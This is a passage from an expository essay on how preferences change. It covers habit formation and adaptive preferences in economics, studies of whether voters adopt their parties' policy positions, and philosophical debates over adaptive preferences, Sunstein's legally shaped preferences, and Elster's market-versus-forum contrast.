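h is the amount of eating out she has come to take for granted, so only meals beyond it give her satisfaction. She first buys h, then splits the remaining money equally because the two terms carry equal weight. Her demand for meals is therefore h + ½(100 − h), or 50 plus a quarter of what she ate last week.

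| | With no habit at the start | After one week's free supply of 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | 50 | 72.5 |
| Week 2 | 62.5 | 68.1 |
| Week 3 | 65.6 | 67.0 |
| In the long run | 66.7 | 66.7 |

Her tastes depend on what she has had, but the free week has no lasting effect because the distance from 66.7 shrinks each week to a quarter of what it was. A restaurant that gave 90 free meals to a woman with no habit would sell her only about 30 extra meals over the rest of her life, three-quarters of them in the first week.

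Day (1986), in *A Note on Endogenous Preferences and Adaptive Economizing*, says economists could safely leave such effects to psychologists if behavior converged quickly and long-run demand looked as if it came from a fixed ranking. The diner meets both conditions. Whatever the prices, she ends up spending two-thirds of her income on meals, just as someone with unchanging tastes would if they gave meals twice the weight of everything else. William Gorman and Pollak showed that long-run demand looks as if it came from a fixed ranking only under rather special conditions.

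Even here, a short study would underestimate the effect of a price change. If the price of meals drops from 1 to 0.8, her demand rises from 66.7 to 79.2 in the first week and eventually to 83.3, so a study that stopped after a week would miss a quarter of the increase.

### A habit that stays

A single week can make a permanent difference only if her purchases can settle at more than one level. This happens in the example if the habit forms only when she had more than 60 meals the week before. Starting from nothing, she now buys 50 every week and never acquires the habit. After the free supply of 90, she buys 72.5, then 68.1, and settles at 66.7 as before, because she never drops below the threshold. This time the free meals permanently raise her demand by a third.

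In both versions, a person who ate out a lot last week tends to eat out more this week. Hendrik Houthakker and Lester Taylor reported this sort of pattern for many goods in 1966, but the pattern alone does not show whether a temporary push would last. Nor does it prove that tastes have changed. As von Weizsäcker observes, someone who used a vacuum cleaner last week will very probably use one this week, because she owns it. (Evidence from brands and diets since 1998 comes closer to answering the question.)

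Von Weizsäcker suspects that many people and countries are stuck at resting points that are not the best available. The British, the Germans and the Swiss finance health care in quite different ways, and each nation strongly prefers its own system. He guesses that the three systems are not equally good, though he does not try to show which is best. He applies the same idea to advertising. Economists used to call persuasive advertising a waste because it distorted people's true preferences, meaning the ones they had before, but he sees no reason to treat those as the true ones. He would object to advertising if it kept people at an inferior resting point that they would otherwise leave, as cigarette advertising might. Applying this test, however, requires a way to judge one resting point inferior to another when people approve of whichever they occupy.

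### Can a chain of improvements lead in a circle?

*The Normative Co-evolution of the Market Economy and Democracy* (von Weizsäcker, 2017) uses the Grimms' tale of Hans in Luck to explain what would ruin the idea of progress when tastes change. Hans trades a lump of gold for something he likes better, trades that for something he likes better still, and ends up with nothing, happy with every trade. If someone then gave him another lump of gold, he could start again. A society of people like Hans could approve every reform without making any progress.

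Von Weizsäcker proved in 1971 that, with two goods, this cannot happen if tastes are what he calls adaptive, meaning that they favor the present state. A person with such tastes accepts a change only if it is good enough to overcome her attachment to what she has, and once she has moved, the old situation loses its appeal. In *The Welfare Economics of Adaptive Preferences*, von Weizsäcker (2005) recalls that many theorists believed the result would fail for three or more goods, and that nobody followed it up. He later extended it to any number of goods.

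The diner from the first version of the example has tastes of the right kind. Here she is offered whole baskets, without prices. We can rank them for her by multiplying what she gets beyond her habit by everything else, (x₁ − h) × x₂, which gives the same order as the logarithms. She starts with basket A and has grown used to it, so h is 25.

| Basket | Meals | Everything else | Score when she accepts it | Score once she is used to it | The same, multiplied by h |
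|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 50 | | 1,250 | 31,250 |
| B | 65 | 32 | 1,280 | 1,040 | 33,800 |
| C | 80 | 22 | 1,045 | 880 | 35,200 |

If someone offers her C straight away, she refuses, because with her present habit C scores 1,210 and A scores 1,250. But she accepts B, which scores 1,280. Once she is used to B, it scores 1,040, so she accepts C, which scores 1,045.

No series of voluntary steps can bring her back to the basket she started with. She accepts a new basket y in place of x only if (y₁ − ½x₁) × y₂ is greater than ½x₁ × x₂. This implies that y₁² × y₂ is greater than x₁² × x₂, because y₁² is never smaller than x₁(2y₁ − x₁); the difference between them is (y₁ − x₁)². Every step she accepts therefore raises the square of meals times everything else, here from 125,000 to 135,200 to 140,800, and returning to the first basket would require it to fall.

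Von Weizsäcker shows that such a number exists much more generally, provided that people want more of every good and that their tastes change smoothly and regularly. It lets him call C better than A even though she would have refused to exchange A for C directly. To conclude that C is better because she can reach it by steps she likes, he needs a further assumption, the Improvement Axiom: people prefer a series of improvements to standing still, even when they know their tastes will change on the way. Vanberg, commenting on the theory, treats this axiom separately from the claim that tastes favor the present state. They are different sorts of claim, and a person could have such tastes and still doubt that she wanted to be led by them.

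The fifth column of the table shows why she might. Each basket is an improvement when she takes it, but after her habit catches up, her score has fallen from 1,250 to 880. This resembles Galbraith's demons. The last column multiplies each score by h. Her habit is already fixed when she makes a choice, so multiplying every option by the same h changes none of her decisions. Yet by this measure she gets steadily better off, perhaps because an experienced diner enjoys her meals more. Her week-by-week choices are consistent with both measures, so a chain of improvements may leave her no better off even if it cannot go in a circle.

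This stability also brings inertia. Von Weizsäcker argues that people with such tastes who approve of a project beforehand will generally still approve of it after it has changed their tastes. But they will also turn down projects they would have been glad of afterward, as the diner turned down C. He thinks society would stagnate if a majority had to approve every new product. He therefore relies on entrepreneurs who act without asking for approval, and names Steve Jobs as someone who foresaw how customers' preferences would change once a product was on sale.

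Galbraith would have recognized this figure but would not have seen a hero. In the 2017 paper, von Weizsäcker's safeguard is that no one should have a monopoly of influence over people's preferences, which is close to Hayek's answer. He supports the claim that real tastes favor the present state with examples, such as the Prussians who had to be pushed into eating potatoes and then preferred them. He also suggests that the West's escape from stagnation is a kind of proof, but that seems weak because economic growth has many other possible explanations.

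### Fixed tastes and a changing stock

George Stigler and Gary Becker, of the University of Chicago, thought economists should not talk about changing tastes at all. Their 1977 article *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* proposed to treat tastes as stable over time and much the same for everybody. In their view, an economist who says that people behave differently because their tastes differ has only restated what needs explaining.

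One of Stigler and Becker's cases was Marshall's music lover, whose taste for music, they said, stays the same while his skill at listening grows. Past listening builds a stock of skill that lets him enjoy each hour more, so he spends more hours on music. For harmful addictions, the stock built up by past use makes each dose less effective, so the user needs more of the drug to get the same effect.

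The diner fits this description. Her formula can describe a ranking of meals and everything else that changes with last week's meals, or a fixed ranking of meals, everything else and last week's meals. Either way, her demand is 50 plus a quarter of last week's amount. Her preference is still endogenous in the sense used here, because how she ranks this week's options depends on what she was offered last week.

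The new description is useful for prediction if researchers can measure the stock, such as the number of cigarettes smoked over the past five years. It is much less useful if they can observe the stock only through the behavior it is supposed to explain. Becker had complained that an economist could explain anything by assuming that tastes had changed, but an economist could explain just as much by assuming an unobservable stock of appreciation.

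Becker and Kevin Murphy made a bolder claim in *A Theory of Rational Addiction* (1988). Their consumer knows how today's consumption will affect her wants tomorrow, and takes this into account. Suppose the diner will live for two weeks, starts without a habit, and cares equally about both weeks. If she ignores the future, she buys 50 meals in the first week. If she foresees that the habit will make her second week less satisfying, as in the table's fifth column, she buys 36. If she foresees that it will make that week more satisfying, as in the last column, she buys 55.

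Because a consumer with foresight chooses her own future habit, we can infer from her purchases whether she regards it as a burden or a benefit, which we could not do when she chose week by week. The theory also makes the distinctive prediction that if the government announces a cigarette tax for next year, smokers should cut down now, because the habit has become more expensive to keep. Becker and Murphy, with Michael Grossman, later reported that future prices affected American cigarette sales. But Christopher Auld and Paul Grootendorst found in 2004 that the usual statistical test, applied to total sales, could make milk look addictive too. A good fit in such data is therefore not strong evidence that smokers plan ahead.

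The conclusions about welfare depend on that planning. If smokers foresaw the whole course of their habit when they began, a tax meant to protect them from themselves would only make them worse off, though the harm they do to others might still justify one. If they didn't, we can infer little from their first cigarette about whether they are better off as smokers. An observer who sees the diner buy 50 meals can't tell whether she hasn't thought about the habit or expects it to do her neither good nor harm. Von Weizsäcker doubts that anyone could carry out the lifetime calculation the theory requires. He adds that a fixed ranking of possible future tastes brings back the assumption of fixed preferences at a higher level.

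### When the seller chooses the experiences

Becker and Murphy assume that a consumer knows her own tastes perfectly. Della Lena, Muscillo and Pin (2026), in *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried*, also treat tastes as fixed, but their consumer has to estimate from experience how much she likes each good. A seller decides which goods she experiences together. After each purchase, she compares her satisfaction with what she expected and uses the difference to revise her estimates.

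Suppose two goods are each worth 1 to a consumer, but she thinks the first is worth 0.9 and the second 1.2. If she tries the second good alone, she will on average be disappointed and correct her estimate. A seller who knows her errors can prevent this by selling two units of the first good together with one of the second. She expects 0.9 + 0.9 + 1.2 = 3 from the package and on average gets 3, so she has no reason to revise either estimate, however often she buys it.

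Other packages can make one of her estimates worse. Suppose the seller combines three units of the first good with one of the second. She expects 3.9 and gets 4 on average, but she can't tell which good accounts for the difference. If she has previously tried each good once by itself, the best statistical method attributes part of the difference to each, and her estimates rise to about 0.93 and 1.21. She now overrates the second good even more, though she has reasoned correctly from what she experienced.

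A seller who knows nothing about a consumer's tastes can still affect how fast she learns them. Della Lena and colleagues show that the seller slows her most by continuing to offer the combinations that have dominated her past consumption, because she learns little new from them. To speed up her learning at the next step, the seller should vary the goods in ways that break up the usual combinations. Over a long period, no series of equally sized packages gives a smaller total expected squared error in her estimates than trying each good by itself equally often. With n goods and t trials, each good gets t/n trials, so its expected squared error is n/t times the variance of the noise, and the total for all n goods is n²/t times that variance.

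The seller does not always gain from keeping the consumer ignorant. A monopolist in the model charges whatever she believes a package is worth. If she overrates a good that is profitable to sell, he will try to preserve her mistake, but if the good that suits her best would earn him even more once she appreciated it, he will help her discover it. The paper suggests that Microsoft's bundling of Internet Explorer with Windows may have preserved consumers' mistakes, while the Office suite may have helped people who wanted Word discover Excel. If the consumer's mistakes only raise the price she pays, the seller gains what she loses, but if they also change which goods he sells her, the two are worse off in total, and in some cases each is worse off.

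Della Lena and colleagues use box-office takings from 680 films to illustrate how the estimates move, with actors as the goods and films as the packages, but they do not offer this as a test of the theory. Their main results also concern a single seller, and they leave competition between sellers for later work. Hayek objected to Galbraith that producers have rivals, and here a rival could do much to counter the seller's influence by selling the overrated good on its own.

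## 1964 to today: do voters' policy wants follow what parties offer?

Economists argued for thirty years about whether sellers create wants, partly because a sale looks the same whether or not the seller formed the buyer's taste. Votes likewise don't show whether politicians formed the voters' preferences, but researchers can ask people which policies they want before and after a party takes a position. These interviews, and more recently experiments, have made it possible to test Schumpeter's claim that voters have little will of their own on questions remote from their daily lives and that politicians supply one.

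### Answers that change as if at random

In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), the political scientist Philip Converse analyzed surveys in which interviewers asked the same Americans the same policy questions three times, about two years apart. On a typical question, only about 65% of people took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 50% expected if everyone had answered by tossing a coin.

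People's first and second answers were also equally good predictors of their third. If people had been gradually changing their minds, the second answer should have been the better predictor. Converse concluded that most questions divided the public into people with firm opinions and people who answered at random, plus a few who had really changed their minds. On whether government or private business should provide things like housing and electric power, a model with only the first two groups fit the answers almost perfectly.

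We can estimate the size of the two groups if we assume that both answers are equally popular. If a share s of people have firm opinions and the rest pick one of the two answers at random, the proportion who give the same answer twice is s + (1 − s)/2. Setting this equal to 13/20 gives s = 0.3, so seven people in ten would have no real opinion on the typical question.

Critics replied that the answers might be unstable because surveys measure opinions badly. Suppose that everyone has a firm opinion, but that vague wording or haste makes each person give the wrong answer 22.6 percent of the time. The two accounts then make these predictions:

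| Share giving the same answer | Three in ten firm, the rest guessing | Everyone firm, with errors |
|---|---|---|
| Twice | 65% | 65% |
| Three times | 47.5% | 47.5% |
| Four times | 38.8% | 36.1% |

In this simple case, three interviews aren't enough to tell whether most people have no opinion or everybody has one. *Nonattitudes and American Public Opinion* applied a different statistical model to the same interviews and rejected the idea that only 20 to 30 percent of Americans had true attitudes. In 2008 Stephen Ansolabehere, Jonathan Rodden and James Snyder showed that people look much more consistent when researchers average their answers to many questions on the same broad subject, because averaging cancels out much of the error.

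Converse had anticipated the objection. He found that people who had raised a controversy unprompted in interviews answered the standard question about it much more consistently than others did. Everyone had heard the same wording, so the wording alone can't explain why other people's answers were inconsistent. Both sides are probably partly right. Many people have steady broad leanings, as Downs assumed, but no definite opinion on a particular policy. A party could then fill in the details, though Converse's data don't show that parties do this, since people who answer at random aren't following anybody.

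### Following a party or choosing one

Voters tend to agree with the party they vote for. Achen and Bartels (2006), in *It Feels Like We're Thinking*, recall three explanations that Richard Brody and Benjamin Page gave in 1972. People may choose a party because they like its policies, adopt the policies of a party they like for other reasons, or wrongly imagine that their party agrees with them. A single survey cannot distinguish between these explanations, and for a long time elaborate statistical methods did little better. In 1979 two teams analyzed the same American survey data and published very different conclusions in the same issue of a journal.

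The political scientist Gabriel Lenz used repeated interviews with the same people to compare their policy views and preferred candidates before and after the campaign taught some of them where the candidates stood. In the 2000 presidential campaign, people who already favored investing Social Security funds in the stock market became no more likely to support George W. Bush, who shared their view, after learning the candidates' positions on it. But people who already supported Bush became significantly more likely to favor the investment after learning those positions.

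Lenz (2009), in *Learning and Opinion Change, Not Priming*, found the same sequence in four cases. People learned where their party or candidate stood and then often adopted that position. His book *Follow the Leader?* extended the work to British, Canadian and Dutch elections. Voters did change their minds about candidates when their views of performance changed, such as how well a president had managed the economy.

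Lenz's method can only detect policy voting among people who learn a party's position during a campaign. In *Voters' choices based on performance, not policy* (2012), a University of California press release about his book, Lenz acknowledges that some voters care deeply about policy but seem to decide before campaigns begin. Someone who joined a party ten years ago because of its stand on abortion will not show up in his data as a policy voter.

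Lenz also used a single 2012 YouGov poll, which is weaker evidence. Among people who knew where the parties stood on abortion, 74 percent of those who wanted it always legal approved of Barack Obama's handling of the war in Afghanistan, against 14 percent of those who wanted it never legal. The pattern disappeared among people who didn't know the parties' positions. Lenz argues that only voters following their party can produce such a gap between unrelated issues. But a religious upbringing, for example, might make a person both oppose abortion and distrust Obama, and people who know the parties' positions may have more consistent opinions overall.

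Experiments avoid this problem because the researcher decides who hears what. In *The Causal Effects of Elite Position-Taking on Voter Attitudes*, Broockman and Butler (2017) persuaded eight Democratic state legislators in the American Midwest to send their constituents letters with randomly chosen content. The letters took positions that the recipients had not supported in an earlier phone survey, on issues such as the minimum wage and marijuana. A week after the letters arrived, interviewers asked the constituents for their views in a phone survey that appeared unrelated to the letters.

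In the first experiment, one legislator wrote to a random half of 1,146 constituents and sent the others nothing. Among the 395 people whom callers reached again, being sent a letter raised agreement with his position by about 6.5 percentage points. Only a little over half of those sent a letter remembered getting anything from him, so the effect on those who read it was probably larger.

The second experiment involved seven legislators, 17 issues and more than 1,000 voters. Each voter got a letter that either didn't discuss policy, stated the legislator's position with hardly any justification, or argued for it at length. On a scale from 0 (disagree) to 1 (agree), the bare statement moved opinion 0.04 toward the legislator's position. The longer argument moved it 0.02, and the difference between the two could easily be chance. Voters also didn't punish legislators for disagreeing with them.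 The results rule out a drop in approval of more than about 0.03 on a similar scale.

These effects are small, but the treatment was only one letter from a state politician. Including arguments didn't increase the effects, which counts against the idea that politicians lead mainly by persuading. We still can't tell from this whether the voters' aims had changed, because a voter may reasonably assume that her representative knows more than she does about pension plans.

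Donald Trump has taken both liberal and conservative positions on the same issues at different times, and Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope used this in *Does Party Trump Ideology?* (2019). They told some people that Trump had taken a liberal position on a policy, told others that he had taken a conservative one, and compared their answers with those of people who were told of no Trump position. Many Republicans moved toward whichever position they heard was Trump's. Those who knew little about politics, identified strongly as Republicans, approved of Trump, or called themselves conservatives were the most likely to move. The result for conservatives is the strongest evidence against Downs's picture, because conservatives with fixed tastes should have been the hardest to move with a liberal statement.

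### When a real party reverses itself

Survey experiments may exaggerate parties' influence on voters by making sure they see the parties' positions, or understate it by mentioning those positions only once. Real cases of a party reversing its position would be a better test, but they are rare, and researchers usually learn of them too late to measure opinion beforehand.

For *How Political Parties Shape Public Opinion in the Real World*, Slothuus and Bisgaard (2021) interviewed the same Danes five times in 2010 and 2011, hoping that parties would change their welfare policies as the country dealt with the financial crisis. Major parties, including the prime minister's, then surprised observers twice, first by proposing to cut an unemployment insurance program by half and later by proposing to abolish a popular early retirement scheme. On both issues, the parties' supporters moved about 15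 percentage points toward the new position, compared with similar people whose party had kept its old one. Many went from opposing the cuts to supporting them.

Less than two months separated the interviews before and after one of the reforms, so little else had time to cause the change. The parties no doubt argued for their new policies as well as announcing them, so the panel, unlike the letters, can't separate deference from persuasion. It does show that voters also follow parties on well-known issues and outside artificial surveys.

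A Finnish study found much the same after a center-left government cut a benefit against its own ideology. Nemčok, Wass and Vesa (2025), in *Partisan Influence on Policy Preferences in Retrenching the Welfare State*, surveyed about 2,100 people in September 2020 and 1,700 of them again the following February. In between, the government decided to phase out the "retirement tube," which let older workers who lost their jobs draw earnings-related benefits until they retired. Support for abolishing it rose by 17 to 22 points among voters of most governing parties and by 6 points among voters of the Left Alliance. On a four-point scale, voters of governing parties moved 0.41 toward the reform and opposition voters moved 0.13.

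Respondents read in the second questionnaire that parliament had just approved the reform, which may itself have made government supporters more favorable. The analysis also left out anyone who had changed parties between the interviews, so it missed people who left their party because of the cut. There can't have been many, since only 30 respondents moved to opposition parties.

### Stable polls and stubborn arguments

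In *The Rational Public* (1992), a study of fifty years of American polls, Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro argued that collective opinion is stable and sensible even if individuals' answers are shallow and changeable. Their reason, quoted in Magazinnik's lecture *The Rational Voter*, is that people's random departures from their long-term opinions may cancel out in a large sample. Suppose that only 30 percent of people have a real opinion, that they favor a policy by two to one, and that everyone else tosses a coin. Every large poll will then show about 55 percent in favor, which is the side most people with real opinions prefer.

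This is a good answer to anyone who thinks Converse's findings make polls meaningless, but a much weaker one to Schumpeter, because random errors cancel out while a party leader's announcement pushes millions of people in the same direction. Polls can also stay level while many people follow their parties. If two parties with 40 percent of the voters each take opposite sides and each wins over 15 percent of its own supporters, 12 percent of all voters will have changed their minds, but the national figure won't have moved.

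Ben Tappin, Adam Berinsky and David Rand (2023) provide stronger evidence against the idea of a manufactured will. They showed 4,531 Americans arguments and evidence on 24 policy issues, sometimes adding that the leader of the person's own party, Trump or Joe Biden, took the opposite view. The leaders' positions influenced people, often more than the arguments did. But the arguments were about as persuasive whether or not people were told their leader disagreed. People seemed to treat their leader's view as one more piece of information alongside the arguments.

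According to Hertz (2021), the political scientists Anthony Fowler and William Howell even found that partisans move toward positions taken by the other party's leaders. Party loyalty can't explain this shift, but it could happen if voters treat a leader's position as evidence about a policy. In that case, some of what looks like manufactured will is only a change of belief, like the shopper's switch to frozen vegetables.

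An experiment by Thomas Strandberg and colleagues (2018) is harder to explain this way. Participants rated their agreement with statements on political issues, and the researchers secretly moved some of the ratings to the opposite side of the scale. They then showed participants the altered answers and asked one group to confirm them and another to explain them as well. Participants corrected only about half of the changes. When they rated the same issues again, later in the session and a week afterward, their views had shifted toward the altered answers. The shift was considerably larger in the group that had been asked for explanations. The researchers ran the experiment with 140 people and got the same results with another 232.

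Participants were misled only about their own earlier answers. No politician had endorsed anything, and nobody had offered new facts about the policies. Participants may have assumed they had reasons for those answers, but a person with a definite ranking of the options would presumably have noticed the switch. They noticed about half the time. Those with better analytical skills caught more of the changes, but those more involved in politics were no better at it, which fits Schumpeter's low opinion of political reasoning even among people who take an interest.

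### Are wants firmer close to home?

Schumpeter expected people's wants to become firmer as issues came closer to their daily lives, and Converse's interviews mostly support this. Answers about jobs and school desegregation were among the most stable, and answers about foreign aid were much less stable. The exception was the domestic question about housing and electric power, which had the least stable answers of all. Almost everyone uses both, but the question was about the proper roles of government and business, which many people had probably never considered.

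Converse's explanation differed somewhat from Schumpeter's. He thought people had steadier opinions on policies that plainly helped or hurt a group they could picture. Most Americans in the 1950s had feelings about black people, for or against, and could answer questions about desegregation accordingly. By Schumpeter's reasoning, many of them should have had weak views, because they had no personal stake in the matter and no responsibility for it.

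In Achen and Bartels's model, closeness matters for another reason. A voter estimates where she stands on a new issue by averaging her vague initial guess, her leaning toward a party and any reports she has received, with more weight on the sources that seem more precise. Suppose her initial guess is 0 with a weight of 1, her party leaning points to +6 with a weight of 2, and each report points to −6 with a weight of 1. With no reports, her estimate is 12/3 = 4, close to her party's position. After three reports it is (12 − 18)/6 = −1, and after twelve it is −4.

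Direct experience can outweigh all of this. Achen and Bartels mention a woman who has had an abortion and is asked about abortion. If her experience also points to −6 but has a weight of 20, it brings her estimate to about −4.7 without any reports. They add that most citizens have no such experience on most political issues. The voter therefore relies on her party about distant matters because she lacks evidence, which gives Schumpeter's result without his premise that she lacks the will.

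In *Party over Pocketbook*, Slothuus and Bisgaard tested whether people follow their party even when an issue strongly affects their own lives. They surveyed 1,628 Danish public employees during a pay dispute in 2018, after employers had threatened to lock out 250,000 workers. About half of those surveyed expected to take part in a strike or lockout. A Social Democratic mayor had just replaced a Liberal one as chair of the employers' organization, so the researchers could truthfully link the employers' position to either party.

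Among Social Democratic employees, average support for the unions' demands was 0.80 out of 1 when the questions named no party. It was 0.72 when the questions named the Social Democrats as siding with the employers, and 0.84 when they named the Liberals. The 0.08 drop is about as large as in studies of issues that hardly affect people's lives, even though these employees' own pay was at stake. But very few employees went over to the employers' side. They mainly became less extreme in their support. When the Liberals opposed the demands, 32 percent strongly supported nearly all of them, compared with 9 percent when their own party did.

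The Finnish study found no such protection. Employed people aged 55 to 63, who stood to lose most from the end of the retirement tube, moved toward the government's position as much as everyone else. Perhaps they didn't think they would lose their jobs. Danish public employees in 2018 were reading about their own lockout in the newspaper, while Finns with secure jobs had to imagine being dismissed. Schumpeter stressed how vividly people feel a policy's consequences, and that may matter more here than whether the policy could affect them.

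The response to George W. Bush's Social Security plan suggests, though not conclusively, that voters can resist a leader. In 2005 he toured the country to promote private investment accounts, and disapproval of his handling of the issue rose from 48 to 64 percent between his State of the Union address and June, according to Brookings (2016). Pensions affect people directly, so many may have been defending a firm preference. But Democrats in Congress uniformly opposed the plan, so some of the new critics could have been following their own leaders. Five years earlier, Bush's supporters had moved toward the same general idea.

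Whether people have already made up their minds also matters. *Priming Predispositions and Changing Policy Positions* (2014) argues that publicity about an issue leads people with settled attitudes to apply them, while people with less settled attitudes change their opinions to fit their other commitments. Thomas Carsey and Geoffrey Layman found in 2006 that Americans who thought an issue important and knew the parties differed on it tended to change their party to match their view, while others were more likely to change their view to match their party. John Zaller's earlier work had described public opinion as largely led by elites, but he later admitted that it had left out several kinds of voters who are harder to shape, including those devoted to a single issue, such as a distant war.

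### Parties that make their own supporters

Most of this research looks at what parties tell voters. In *Exogenous Voter Preferences and Parties with State Power* (1981), Patrick Dunleavy and Hugh Ward focused more on how a governing party can use the state to change voters' preferences. They criticized Downs and his successors for assuming that parties must take those preferences as given.

Dunleavy later described several ways to do this. A government can move people into groups that tend to support it, such as by selling public housing to its tenants, as Margaret Thatcher's government did on a large scale in Britain. It can also improve one group's position relative to another's, or manage events, such as a foreign crisis, to make its policies look more attractive.

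A tenant who buys her home may stop caring about rents and start wanting low mortgage rates. The government's offer would then have changed her ranking of policies, though her underlying aim, cheap housing, may be the same. Schumpeter's propaganda depends on inattention, whereas this method should work best on voters who understand their interests and vote accordingly, so better information would offer no protection. The effect is hard to measure because tenants who chose to buy may already have leaned toward the Conservatives.

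Dunleavy and Ward also cite the political scientist Charles Lindblom, who distinguished preferences from "volitions". A person can discover a preference in herself, but voting also involves analysis and moral judgment, and produces a volition that did not exist before. On this view, attempts to find a voter's true policy preference may often fail because she has not formed one yet. That isn't necessarily a defect in her, since people often form their views while deciding.

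The economist Randall Holcombe gives parties an even larger role. In *Following Their Leaders*, he argues that people first become attached to a party, an ideology or a leader, then take most of their policy views from it. A review for the Cato Institute compares them to football fans who learn their team's songs. One vote almost never decides an election, so a voter loses nothing by adopting her party's whole program, even if some of it would harm her. Changing her mind about the party would be more painful, because she would have to give up part of her identity and admit a mistake.

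Converse's interviews support part of this. People's party loyalties were far more stable than their opinions on any policy, which he found ironic because a party is supposed to be a means to the policies. In *Putting partisan influence into political context*, Nemčok, Wass and Vesa found that Finns with strong party attachments responded more to their party on the unpopular benefit cut, while those with weak attachments came around later. But the Danish employees also had party attachments, and they still did not move to the employers' side.

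The theory also leaves open how people acquire their attachments. One voter may have picked her party because of one policy she cares about, and adopted its views on everything else, such as tariffs. She has her own reason for following that party, and she may leave if it changes course on the policy that brought her in. Another voter may have inherited the same party from her parents and taken all her views from it. The party could reverse its position on any of them with little risk of losing her, unless the results were bad enough for her to notice.

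## 1982 to 2021: which preferences should count when preferences move

A party that wins its supporters over to a benefit cut can then cite their support as a reason for the cut. This seems wrong, but it is hard to say why, because the supporters now do want it. In *Sour grapes* (1982), the Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster approached the problem through the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. If welfare consists in getting what one wants, the fox loses nothing by going without grapes. But he thinks they are sour only because he is sure he will never get them, so Elster argued that it is difficult to defend the distribution of grapes by pointing to the fox's preferences.

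Elster called such wants adaptive preferences, because the fox has adjusted them to what he can have. The phrase is more often used in this sense than in von Weizsäcker's. Elster also described people who want things only while they can't have them, so anyone who tries to respect such a want by satisfying it will end it.

### Adapting without noticing

Elster thought that a person could deliberately cultivate tastes she can satisfy and still be autonomous. He called this character planning. The fox, by contrast, is unaware of the process that changes his mind. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the book that grew out of the essay, Elster noted that such changes tend to go further than they need to. They also usually make people think less of the options they lack, whereas character planning teaches them to value the ones they have.

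Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, finds three accounts in Elster's book of how the fox differs from the planner, and rejects them all. The first is that adaptation is a purely causal process, but deliberate changes of character have causes too. The second is that adaptation is unconscious, but so is getting hungry, which doesn't threaten anyone's autonomy. The third is that drives shape the fox's preferences, whereas the planner's are shaped by higher-order preferences, meaning preferences about which preferences to have. Colburn answers this with an example from the philosopher Marilyn Friedman. A woman brought up to obey her husband doesn't want to wash the dishes, and wishes she had no disobedient wants. If that wish unconsciously suppresses her reluctance, a higher-order preference has shaped what she wants, yet she seems no more autonomous than the fox.

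Colburn's answer is that adaptation depends on covert influence, meaning that the person is necessarily unaware of what explains her preference. A fox who admitted that he called the grapes sour because he couldn't reach them would struggle to keep believing they were sour. But someone who took up walking because she couldn't afford a car can admit this and enjoy her walks as much as before. This suggests testing for adaptation by telling people where their preference came from and seeing whether it survives. The test will miss some cases, since a smoker may know that an advertisement got him to start smoking and still crave cigarettes.

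### Contented people

The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum worried about adaptation among people who have very little. In a health survey in Singur, near Calcutta, in 1944, the year after the great Bengal famine, nearly half the widowers described themselves as ill or in indifferent health, but only 2.5 percent of the widows did. Sen, who drew attention to these figures in the 1980s, thought the widows were probably the more deprived group and had learned to expect little. Nussbaum wrote about Jayamma, a woman in Kerala who had carried bricks at a kiln for decades. Men could move up to better-paid work and women could not, and Jayamma seemed to accept this as the way things were.

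If Sen and Nussbaum are right, contentment is poor evidence that people are doing well. That doesn't entitle outsiders to overrule them, and critics such as Uma Narayan and Serene Khader have objected that talk of adaptive preferences makes overruling them too easy. A woman who eats last so that her children have enough, or who obeys a custom she dislikes to keep her place in the family, may know what she wants and be making the best bargain she can. In the textbook model, the problem is her options rather than how she ranks them. An outsider who calls her preferences deformed has misread her and gained an excuse to ignore what she says.

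Nussbaum replies that governments should guarantee people certain opportunities and let them decide whether to use them. A person with plenty of food can still choose to fast. This greatly weakens the complaint about paternalism. But somebody still has to decide which opportunities come first when money is short, and Jayamma's own priorities may reflect what she has learned to expect.

### Preferences that the law helped to form

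The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein extended the argument to people who are not especially deprived. In *After the Rights Revolution* (1990) he argued that the law helps form the preferences that governments claim to respect, so a government can't be neutral by deferring to them. Suppose the courts have long allowed factories to fill a town with smoke. Residents may come to see dirty air as normal and care little about making it cleaner. A government that declines to regulate because the residents don't mind is relying on an attitude that earlier legal decisions helped to create. Leaving the matter to the market would not avoid this problem, since a market can operate only after the law has settled who owns what.

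Sunstein's argument removes one defense of existing law, that it simply gives people what they want, but it doesn't show that any particular change would be better. A clean air law would also shape attitudes, and in ten years its supporters could defend it by citing a preference for clean air that the law had helped create.

The problem is particularly awkward for cost-benefit analysis, in which economists add up how much money a project is worth to everyone it affects and compare the total with its cost. They can ask what people would pay to get something or what they would accept to give it up. In 1974 Judd Hammack and Gardner Brown reported that duck hunters would pay an average of $247 each to preserve a marsh but would want $1,044 each to agree to its loss. Suppose that draining the marsh would bring a developer $600 per hunter. If the developer has the right to drain it, the hunters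 won't offer enough to stop him, and the analysis favors draining. If the hunters have the right to keep it, he can't afford to buy them out, and the analysis favors keeping the marsh. The legal rule affects the valuations used to judge it, so the analysis supports whichever rule is in place, much as each employee approved of the bus or bicycle they had received.

Not all of this gap is a change of taste, because a hunter can't pay more than he has but can ask for any amount. Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler (1990) avoided this problem by giving some people coffee mugs and asking how much they would sell them for, while asking others to choose between a mug and various sums of money. Both groups were choosing between going home with a mug and going home with cash. In one experiment the typical owner wanted $7.12, while the typical chooser valued the mug at $3.12. Charles Plott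 and Kathryn Zeiler found in 2005 that the gap for mugs could disappear when people had training and paid practice, so some of it may come from misunderstanding the procedure. But governments usually survey people who have had neither, and they have to decide whether to ask what people would pay or what they would accept.

### Adding up wants or changing them

If markets and laws can't avoid influencing what people want, people might do better to change their wants openly, through discussion. Elster, in *The Market and the Forum* (1986), contrasts this idea with social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine individual rankings into a collective one. Social choice theorists assume that people's rankings are given and that the available options don't influence them. Elster thinks this treats citizens like shoppers. A shopper's preferences can be decisive because, and to the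 extent that, her choices affect only herself. A voter's choices also affect other people, who may reasonably object if those choices come from spite or sour grapes.

Supporters of the market view can answer that the only alternative is for somebody to censor people's preferences, and that power-seekers would misuse any institution with that job. Elster replies that people can also revise their own preferences through public debate, an idea he takes, in somewhat simplified form, from the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. A speaker in a public debate can't easily defend a policy by saying that it would be good for him, so he has to appeal to the common good, and someone who keeps doing that will eventually come to care about it.

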